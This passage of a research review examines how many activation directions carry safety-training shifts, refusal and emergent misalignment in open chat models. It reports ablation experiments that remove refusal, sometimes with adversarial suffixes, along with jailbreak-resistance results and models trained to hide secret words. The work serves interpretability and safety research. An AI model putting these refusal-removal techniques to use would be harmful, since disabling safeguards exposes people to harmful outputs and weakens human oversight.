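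Nakamura tested whether the count responds to the structure of a shift by training a small network with 128 hidden units on a classification task. The network also had to follow a "safety" rule on a small part of its inputs. Installing the rule by adding one vector gave a count of 1, and fine-tuning all the weights gave about 22. Fine-tuning with a penalty that favoured spread-out shifts gave between 42 and 52.

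Two of the networks trained with this penalty had nearly the same count, about 51. After Nakamura removed the 40 leading directions, the network trained with a moderate penalty followed the rule every time, but compliance fell from 71% to 10% in the one trained with a penalty ten times stronger. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee that safety behaviour will survive the loss of some directions.

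### Why subtracting the mean changes the count

When Nakamura subtracted the mean from the template-matched differences, the counts rose from 12, 17 and 16 to about 78, 76 and 80. This happened because the counts depend on shares of the total, and the mean had made up most of it.

Suppose 94% of the squared length of the differences lies along one shared direction and the remaining 6% is spread evenly over 80 others. Each of the 80 holds 0.075%, so reaching 95% takes the shared direction and 14 others, or 15 in total. Subtracting the mean removes the shared direction. Each of the 80 then holds 1.25% of what is left, so reaching 95% of that takes 76 directions.

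Nakamura's results look much like this example, although the real remainder is unlikely to be spread so evenly. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the uncentred count in the middle layers to 1 in Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 in Qwen. A single direction therefore holds at least 80% of the squared length in Llama and Gemma.

Both counts are correct. The lower one, from the uncentred matrix, describes the whole movement of the activations, most of which is the same for every harmful request, while the higher one, from the centred matrix, describes how the movement varies between requests. The uncentred matrix is the more natural starting point for repair, because the mean may be the damage to undo. But its count mostly reflects the size of the mean relative to everything else, so it makes sense to report the mean's share and the centred count separately.

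The difference-in-differences counts are high for a similar reason. Training shifts the activations for harmless questions in much the same direction as those for harmful requests, so subtracting the average harmless shift removes most of the shared movement and leaves the more varied part.

The number of inputs also limits the count of directions, here to 200, or 199 after centring. This limit doesn't seem to affect the uncentred count. In a middle layer of Llama, that count was 9 with 50 inputs, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, and in Gemma it levelled off similarly at 24. Nakamura reports no such test for the centred count. It is already about 40% of the available dimensions, so it could well rise with more inputs.

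Bootstrapping the same 200 inputs doesn't solve this problem. Because it samples with replacement, each resample typically includes only about 126 distinct inputs, and the count comes out too low. In layer 14 of Llama, 95% of the bootstrap counts were between 14 and 17, while the full sample gave 19.

Averaging over layers hides further variation. Qwen's uncentred count averaged 16, but it was 5 in layer 13, 19 in layer 18 and 49 in layer 24. Chopra also found large differences between layers in Gemma 3 1B, though the settings were quite different. Chopra subtracted the mean, pooled all token positions up to a sample of 2,000, and kept enough components to reach 90% of the variance, up to a limit of 50 components. In layer 7, a single component held 68 to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. In layer 22, the largest share held by any component Chopra selected for study was 17 to 33%.

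These results can't be compared directly with Nakamura's, because a limit of 50 components rules out a count of 76 to 80, and pooling all tokens mixes changes at different positions in the text.

### Recovering the refusal direction

The top direction of M is often taken to be the direction in which training moved the model's behaviour. Nakamura tested this by comparing it with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, the chat model's difference-in-means direction for harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarities, ignoring sign, were:

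| Chat model | Naive | Template-matched | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Matching the template reduces the number of directions but barely changes the top one, which still follows the large average shift that harmful and harmless inputs share. Subtracting the shift measured on harmless questions removes most of that shared part and leaves what is specific to harmful requests.

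Some of the agreement is built into the calculation. Let r_chat be the refusal direction before scaling it to length 1, and let r_base be the same difference between averages in the base model. If all the activations come from templated prompts, the mean column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

(chat, harmful − base, harmful) − (chat, harmless − base, harmless) = r_chat − r_base

where each term is an average activation. If the base model did not distinguish harmful from harmless requests at all, this mean would be the refusal direction itself. The high cosines therefore aren't independent evidence for the refusal direction. Qwen's lower cosine could mean that its base model already made more of the distinction, or that the top singular direction lies further from the mean.

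It is also hard to predict behaviour from a cosine. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so even 0.34 is far above chance, but directions with a much higher cosine can still have very different effects. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured the mean shift in activations from base Llama-3.1-8B to a fine-tuned version. Adding this shift to the base model's activations raised the rate at which the model gave in to a cue in the prompt from 18% to about 87%. A shift measured on a different set of prompts had a cosine of about 0.7 with the first, but adding it raised the rate only to 28%.

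A direction found by subtraction is only a candidate until someone tests its effect by ablating it or steering with it. Nakamura ran ablations and found that, in Llama, ranking the directions by singular value gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on refusal.

### Fitting a map from before to after

Another way to find the directions of change is to model how the shift depends on the original activation. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already a chat model, to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They used 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The average harmfulness score under attack fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

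For each layer, they recorded the activation x at the first generated token before training and the corresponding activation T(x) afterwards. They then looked for the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of

‖T(x) − (Wx + b)‖²

If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. The predicted shift is (W − I)x + b.

Suppose training changes each activation x to Wx + b by adding 10 plus twice the first coordinate to the second coordinate. Then W − I has one nonzero entry, a 2, and b contains the 10. The singular value decomposition of W − I gives an input direction, the first axis, and an output direction, the second axis. The activation's coordinate along the input direction determines the size of the variable part of the shift, which moves the activation along the output direction. Pan and colleagues study the input directions, which they call components.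 The constant part of the shift, which dominates Nakamura's uncentred counts, is in b and doesn't affect the rank of W − I.

The effective rank, again counted using a threshold, varied by layer and by training method. Pan and colleagues used supervised training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With supervised training, the rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers at every threshold they tried, peaked around layer 20 of 32, and returned to 1 at the last layer. Their appendix describes the supervised targets as labels marking each prompt safe or unsafe, and a choice between two labels needs only one dimension at the output. With DPO, the rank kept rising through the last layer, perhaps because DPO teaches more varied answers.

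These ranks are uncertain. A share of the squared singular values of W − I equals a share of the actual shift only if activations vary equally in all input directions, which they don't. The fit may also have too little data. Each output coordinate has 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a constant). If each of the 2,600 prompts supplied one activation, many different maps would fit perfectly, and the singular values would depend on which one the solver returned.

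Pan and colleagues have better evidence about individual directions. In later layers, the component with the largest singular value, which they call the dominant component, predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a refusal direction extracted in the usual way. Removing the dominant component of layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse.

In early layers, the refusal direction predicted refusal slightly better than the best of the first 100 components did, though the two were almost perpendicular. Picking the best of 100 makes a high score more likely by chance, but none of the components of the activations themselves predicted refusal when tested the same way. The paper concludes that the usual refusal direction combines several separate features.

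Pan and colleagues interpreted the smaller components by tracing each one to the words that contributed most to it. In layer 14, the dominant component responded to harmful subjects, such as "divisive ideologies". The second responded to words that set up a fictional scene, such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and worked against refusal. The fifth responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and slightly promoted refusal.

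The sixth component's role is the clearest because Pan and colleagues tested it by intervention. It responded when "imagine" appeared together with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Prompts from PAIR, an automated attack, often describe an imaginary scene and include an instruction to begin the answer with such a phrase. Removing the component made the trained model fail to refuse PAIR prompts but left its refusals of other attacks intact. It also raised perplexity on ordinary instructions from 6.59 to 7.32. The model's perplexity before safety training was 7.10.

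Suppressing most of the smaller components together also reduced refusal, even though Pan and colleagues did not suppress the dominant components or any others closely correlated with harmfulness. The smaller components feed into the dominant one in later layers, so restoring only the main refusal direction might not repair damage to the features that activate it.

Pan and colleagues also had another model rewrite harmful prompts to avoid the words that contributed most to refusal. After safety training with 80 examples of each attack, 42% of these rewritten prompts still got through, against at most 12% for the other four attacks in the comparison. The training seems to have partly taught the model to recognise the wording of known jailbreaks.

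### The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Harmful prompts are a natural place to look for the effects of safety training, which changes how a model handles them. Narrow fine-tuning also changes activations on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on invented facts, six on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, and six to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last acquired a liking for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

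One study ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the differences in their middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five tokens. The first few tokens of a random text carry little content, so an average difference there mostly reflects something the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the input.

They then interpreted the average difference in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which next tokens the model assigned the highest probability. At the most informative position, an average of 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of training and the model. For example, the tokens for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks" and "investment". Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with the difference, which made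 its answers to unrelated questions resemble the training data.

For a more objective test, Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the results and five test prompts to try on the models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three models trained on harmful advice. Minder and colleagues' method scored 3.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. It also beat two newer methods that describe activations in words.

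Minder and colleagues also tested whether the average difference affects the model's predictions. In models trained on false facts, they replaced only each activation's component along this direction with the original model's component. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the direction reflects overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for comparison directions. The experiment didn't measure harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether the direction that reveals the topic also causes misalignment.

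The trace depends on how narrow the training data is. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably, and the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training when there were equal numbers of each. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The shift measured in models deliberately trained on narrow data may therefore be more concentrated than the shift ordinary customer fine-tuning would produce.

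The size of the shift also depends on the inputs. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models trained to hide a secret word and found that activations moved roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. They could often recover the word from activations at tokens before the user's message. Those activations are the same for every message, so a difference matrix built from them would have identical columns and a rank of 1, however complicated the effect of training.

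A readable trace still needs a control, because fine-tuning on any set of prompts changes the model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours, and control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Comparison with the controls showed that two apparent detections of a hidden behaviour were false positives. A model without a clear trace may still have a hidden behaviour, because some models with hidden behaviours show very little trace on ordinary text.

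### What to report with a rank

Anyone who publishes a rank for a training shift should state:

- which two versions of the model they compared, and what training separates them;
- whether both versions received the prompts in the same format;
- how many inputs they used, where the inputs came from, and whether the count levels off as the number grows;
- which layers and token positions they measured, with the range across layers as well as the average;
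- whether they subtracted a mean, from which inputs they computed it, and what share of the total it held;
- which estimator and threshold they used, and any limit on the number of components;
- what the same calculation gives on harmless inputs, or for a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

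## Counting the directions that control refusal

Researchers have tested many candidate refusal directions by ablation and steering. Their counts range from one to about twenty, depending on the model and the test.

### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute difference-in-means directions, one for each combination of layer and template token after the user's request. They then used separate validation prompts to choose the direction that stopped refusals when ablated, caused them when added, and changed the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

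The final tests used 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The two interventions also differed in scope, because Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer but added it at only one.

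Ablation had little effect on general ability. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. But scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family.

In Llama 2, the result also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The ablated 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in a standard benchmark without the default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. The figures for the 70B model were 62.9% and 4.4%, while Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed. One direction can therefore account for most of a model's refusals in one setting and few of them in another.

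Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They don't claim that the direction they found is the best one, or that they know what it represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeats the ablation on four models. Refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, and ablating a random direction changed nothing. It is therefore well established that one direction can be enough to control refusal in many models. It is less clear whether that direction is the only one, and whether every model has one.

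### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, finds refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it to meet three conditions. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

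The directions found this way had fewer side effects than difference-in-means directions. Ablating the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to include something unnecessary for refusal.

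Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Given N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, a cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

For N = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. It excludes b₁ − b₂, which is also in the plane, because adding b₁ promotes refusal while subtracting b₂ works against it. Every direction in a refusal cone should meet the search conditions by itself.

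To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But the larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance stopped improving at four dimensions. There is no sharp cut-off, so the dimension of a cone depends on how weak a direction can be and still count.

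Ablating any one direction in a five-dimensional cone is supposed to be enough to stop refusal, so one doesn't have to remove five directions. The cone also doesn't show that refusal has five separate causes. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces the activation (4, 4). Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 4), whose sum is 4, so the model answers. It also answers if we ablate the second axis, or a direction between them such as (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.64, −0.48), whose sum is 0.16.

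Every direction in that quarter of the plane stops refusal when ablated, and adding any of them raises the sum. So the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, although its decision depends on a single number. With five coordinates instead of two, each equal to 4, the sum is 20, and ablating one axis only reduces it to 16. Directions at the edge of a cone therefore become less effective as its dimension grows. The real cones weaken in the same way, though not necessarily for the same reason.

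### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v doesn't change an activation's component along r:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

Perpendicular directions do not necessarily act independently. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds the v-component to the r-component. The r-component normally becomes 3, but ablating v first keeps it at 1.

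Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated the two directions in turn on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The several independent directions mentioned earlier meet this condition with one another and with the difference-in-means direction. Those found later generally had weaker effects, but ablating any of the directions still produced harmful answers far more often than ablating a random direction.

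In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together was more effective at getting past refusal than ablating one, and ablating four or more was more effective than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. Text alone could also affect these directions. Strings appended to harmful requests, and optimised partly to suppress the first independent direction, got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

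These results are good evidence that refusal has several components, but the components may still contribute to one decision. In the example with two coordinates, ablating both axes removes more of the sum than ablating one, even though refusal depends only on the sum. The search may also miss mechanisms that work very differently from the known one, because all the directions were optimised for the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated by intervening on the difference-in-means direction.

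### Eleven reasons to refuse

Joad and colleagues found eleven refusal directions by varying the reason for refusing. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for questions with missing information or requests beyond the model's abilities.

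Ten of the eleven directions subtract the same average activation on harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused request and for harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two refusal directions are 60 degrees apart and their cosine is 0.5. The two kinds of request in a typical pair therefore differ about as much from each other as each does from harmless prompts. That difference can come from what the prompts are about as well as from how the model refuses them.

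Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. The unmodified model had wrongly answered half of those and wrongly refused half of the harmless ones. Stronger steering increased refusals of both kinds of prompt, and the trade-off between correct and wrong refusals was nearly the same for every direction. No direction made the model better at telling which requests to refuse. The directions did change how the model worded its refusals. Depending on the direction, it might cite a policy, ask for missing information or gently change the subject.

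The ablation results depend on which refusals are counted. Ablating the eleven directions one at a time removed at most 14% of refusals overall. But Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction made refusals collapse on prompts from two safety datasets. After the same ablation, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as a person.

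To explain the contrast, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features from a large learned set. Many features were active across several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one subject or style. Steering along any of the directions strengthens the shared features, which probably explains the similar results. Ablating one direction can leave the specialised features of other refusals in place.

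*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows that the measured effect of an intervention also depends on how refusal is defined. In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B-IT at first formally refused every harmful request. After researchers ablated a component associated with one category of request, 75% of its answers were formal refusals, 15% were deflections and 10% were neither. The refusal rate fell by 25 percentage points if only formal refusals count, but by 10 if deflections count too. The remaining answers often discussed the law or the risks without supplying the harmful content.

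### Removing more directions at a time

Instead of testing one direction, Nakamura measured refusal while removing more and more of them. The directions came from the template-matched shift between base and chat models, described in the previous section, in order of singular value. Nakamura ablated them in the middle quarter of the layers and tested each model on 100 new harmful requests. The percentages refused were:

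| Directions removed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama, random directions | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| 1 | 85 | 97 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 54 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 | 24 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 | 1 |

Removing one direction from Gemma-2-9B-it cut its refusal rate from 99% to close to zero. Qwen required removing about ten. Llama still refused 10% of requests after Nakamura removed twenty, and it stopped refusing completely only when he removed twenty directions across more than half of its layers.

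These numbers are upper limits, because the directions are ordered by how far training moved the activations along them, not by how much each one affects refusal. When Nakamura ablated Llama's directions individually, the first lowered refusal to 84%, the second had almost no effect (99%), and the third, fourth and fifth each lowered it to 94%. Arditi and colleagues needed only one well-chosen direction to suppress refusal in the closely related Llama 3 8B, so Llama's refusal may not involve twenty directions. Twenty may be how many directions of the training shift one has to remove to remove enough of the refusal direction.

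The effects of separate ablations aren't additive. Removing five directions from Llama left it refusing more often than removing three did, although neither the fourth nor the fifth raised refusal when removed alone. Nakamura suggests that refusal may be redundant, with some directions compensating for others, but notes that other explanations also fit the data.

Gemma's curve is the simplest, but someone would need to check that the model's answers still make sense. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for 15 key phrases, so a model that wrote nonsense would also appear to have stopped refusing. A judge model checked some of Llama's answers but none of Gemma's. Removing random directions is only a partial control, because the first direction mostly reflects the large average shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, and removing it could disrupt the model more than removing a random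 direction does.

This problem occurred in GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests three directions on it. Ablating a direction averaged over the reasoning text removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Ablating a direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating one from the end of the reasoning turned none.

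Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, presents a cheaper way to find several directions. A predictor learns to distinguish activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the method finds the directions in which its output changes fastest. It takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search. Winninger applied it to four Qwen3 models, which also reason before answering. The percentages of harmful requests that received a harmful answer after ablation were:

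| Model | Difference-in-means direction | 1 direction (new method) | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Removing a single direction barely reduced refusal in the 8B and 14B models, whichever method was used to find it. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on either model. In the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions raised the share of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so part of that model's apparent loss of refusal may be due to general disruption.

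These counts don't match Nakamura's exactly. Winninger removes the first direction fully but the others only partly, according to their importance to the predictor. Winninger's measure is also stricter, because an answer has to contain harmful information as well as avoid refusing.

Winninger concludes that larger models need more directions. The 14B result supports this only weakly, because the model still resisted after five directions were removed and also lost some general ability, which Winninger can't explain. The method may have missed the right directions. Size alone can't be the reason, because removing one direction gave a 78% success rate in the older Qwen 72B. Reasoning may also explain the resistance, since GPT-OSS-20B also resisted single-direction ablation. A model that reasons at length has more chances to recognise a harmful request after first reading the prompt. But neither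 experiment compares otherwise identical models with and without reasoning, so this is still a guess.

### The important direction differs between models

Even where one direction has a strong effect, the same method may not find it in every model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, compared three candidates in six chat models. One was the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. Another was the difference-in-means refusal direction. The third came from contrastive principal component analysis, which looks for a direction v with high variance in the chat model and low variance in the base model. It maximises

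vᵀ(Σ_chat − αΣ_base)v

where each Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and α sets the penalty for variance in the base model. The percentages of 100 harmful requests that each model refused after ablation were:

| Model | No ablation | First component | Contrastive component | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 2 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 84 | 86 | 68 | 86 |
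| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 96 |

Of the three directions, only the first component had a clear effect in Llama, and only the refusal direction did in Qwen and SOLAR. All three had a clear effect in Mistral-7B-v0.2. Removing Llama's fourth principal component raised refusal from 14% to 32%, so some directions reduce refusal.

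The Llama result deserves less weight than the others because the model refused only 14% of requests without ablation, which left few refusals to study. The corresponding rate in Nakamura's experiment was 97%. Different prompt formats or scoring rules may explain the gap.

Lee and colleagues also ablated each direction at only one layer, so later layers could restore the missing component. This may be why Gemma still refused 92% of requests in their test but stopped refusing when Nakamura ablated one direction across a band of layers, although the two directions also differed. Ablating the refusal direction at only the final layer eliminated refusal in the four models of *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, because no later layer could restore the component. A failed ablation at one middle layer therefore doesn't show that a direction is unimportant.

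### Reconciling steering with removal

Steering tends to make refusal look one-dimensional. All eleven of Joad and colleagues' directions had nearly the same effect when used for steering. Every direction in a refusal cone should also induce refusal when added, so a cone shows how many ways there are to produce that effect but not how many distinct effects there are.

Ablation often reveals more directions than steering does, even in the same model. In Qwen3 8B, removing three directions instead of one raised the share of harmful answers from 20% to 62%. But only the first direction reliably caused refusals when Winninger steered with it. The second caused some refusals before the output became nonsense, the third and fourth did very little, and the fifth did nothing.

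Both results make sense if several features contribute to one decision, as in the example with two coordinates. If the features' total lies along one direction, ablating that direction is enough to remove refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found in their models. Ablating individual contributions gives a higher count. Pan and colleagues found that smaller components feed into a dominant one in later layers, which supports this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B may be an exception, since none of the directions tested there removed refusal while keeping the output coherent, but the search may have missed the right direction.

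The count may depend on training as well. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows OLMo, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. After supervised training on example answers, the model refused nearly every harmful request in the test, and ablation reduced refusals. Ablation had a much larger effect in versions that also went through preference training, although the direction had hardly changed.

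According to the same work, training on refusals with more varied openings can raise the stable rank and make ablating a single direction less effective. Some models may therefore depend on one refusal direction partly because the refusals in their training data were all worded similarly.

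## Counting the directions behind emergent misalignment

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ablating a single direction nearly eliminates emergent misalignment on the usual test questions, even though emergent misalignment takes many forms, from sexist remarks to dangerous medical advice, and so could well depend on more directions than refusal does. It is less clear whether that direction is the same after every kind of harmful training, and whether the test questions cover everything that training changed.

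### A direction that transfers between fine-tunes

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using rank-32 LoRA adapters on every matrix in all 48 layers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 18.8% of the questions selected by Betley and colleagues. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold excluding nonsense.

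They computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer, using all the tokens of misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model at any single layer from 12 to 31 produced misaligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in the middle layers, well above the fine-tuned model's rate.

The directions used for ablation came from a smaller medical fine-tune with only nine rank-1 adapters. Ablating a separate direction at each layer lowered its misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, while ablating a single direction lowered it to 1%. Ablating a single direction from this fine-tune also lowered misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in another model, which had 336 rank-32 adapters and was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports.

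The two models learned from different data, and training changed far more weights in the second, so the direction is not specific to one training run. The remaining 4.5% could mean that the sports model also uses other directions, or just that its main direction differs slightly from the medical one.

Soligo and colleagues also computed separate directions for misaligned answers about gender, medicine and money. Steering the chat model with the gender direction made all its misaligned answers sexist. The three directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, which therefore accounts for between 42% and 90% of their squared length. Each may be a mixture of general misalignment and a topic, so the steering result doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for sexism.

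### Nearly perpendicular directions with the same effect

A single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. For an input x, it adds

ΔWx = (A·x)B

to a matrix's output, where A and B are fixed vectors. Soligo and colleagues put the adapter on the last matrix of an MLP, whose output goes straight into the residual stream. The adapter therefore steers the model along B, with a strength A·x that varies from token to token.

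The cosine between B and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04, though one would expect the two to be similar. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

One possible explanation is that both vectors contain the same harmful direction, mixed with much that is unrelated. Suppose the difference-in-means direction has a component of 0.55 along the harmful direction, B has one of 0.073, and the remaining parts of the two vectors are orthogonal. Their cosine is then 0.55 × 0.073, or 0.04. Removing the difference-in-means direction from B removes less than 0.2% of B's squared length but 30% of its harmful component.

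When Soligo and colleagues removed the difference-in-means direction from B in a model with one adapter at layer 24, misalignment fell by 30%. It fell by 76% when they ablated the direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24, and by 98% when they ablated it at all layers. They conclude that the direction contains only part of what makes B harmful.

But the 76% doesn't directly measure B's harmful part. Ablation is linear, so ablating the stream after the adapter has acted removes the direction from both B's contribution and the original weights' contribution. The difference between 30% and 76% should therefore come from the original weights. The fine-tuned model seems to depend partly on activity that was already present along this direction.

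The second explanation is that the two vectors differ at layer 24 but have similar effects later. When Soligo and colleagues steered the model with each vector separately, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in later layers reached 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one, two nearly perpendicular directions don't necessarily mean two mechanisms.

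Training does seem to produce some separation, though. In the model with nine adapters, Soligo and colleagues trained classifiers on the adapters' strengths, A·x, to distinguish kinds of answer. Two adapters were important for distinguishing misaligned medical answers from other misaligned answers, and six others for recognising misalignment outside medicine. Steering with subsets of the adapters gave results consistent with this division. The best classifier was only 69% accurate, but the results suggest that the fine-tuned model learned both a narrow medical behaviour and a general one.

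### How much different fine-tunes share

Independent measurements support a shared direction in this model. Nadaf measured how three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, had each shifted the activations. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three shifts, their similarity was 0.90 on an index where adapters with random weights scored 0.11. The index stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers.

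Fine-tuning on one subject also affected answers on another. Nadaf measured the difference between the log-probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. Fine-tuning on financial advice shifted this difference towards the misaligned answer by 51 nats (units of natural logarithm) on medical questions, and fine-tuning on medical advice shifted it by 11 nats on financial questions.

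Harmless training can also greatly raise the log-probability of misaligned answers. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of harmful data over four subjects, this log-probability rose by 128 nats. Harmless data spread the same way raised it by 115 nats. The difference was much clearer in the judge's ratings, with 26.9% of answers rated misaligned after the harmful mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one.

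Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects and computed a difference-in-means misalignment direction for each. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time (each layer has several, working in parallel) from the fine-tuned model into the original. They scored each head by how far this moved the activation towards the misalignment direction at layer 23.

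Out of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three models. If the top five were random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001, although heads near layer 23 may have had an advantage. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
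|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Copying the three shared heads' outputs between the fine-tuned models also recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the models share a mechanism, but it comes from nine test prompts. It also doesn't show how many directions are involved, because one head can write along many.

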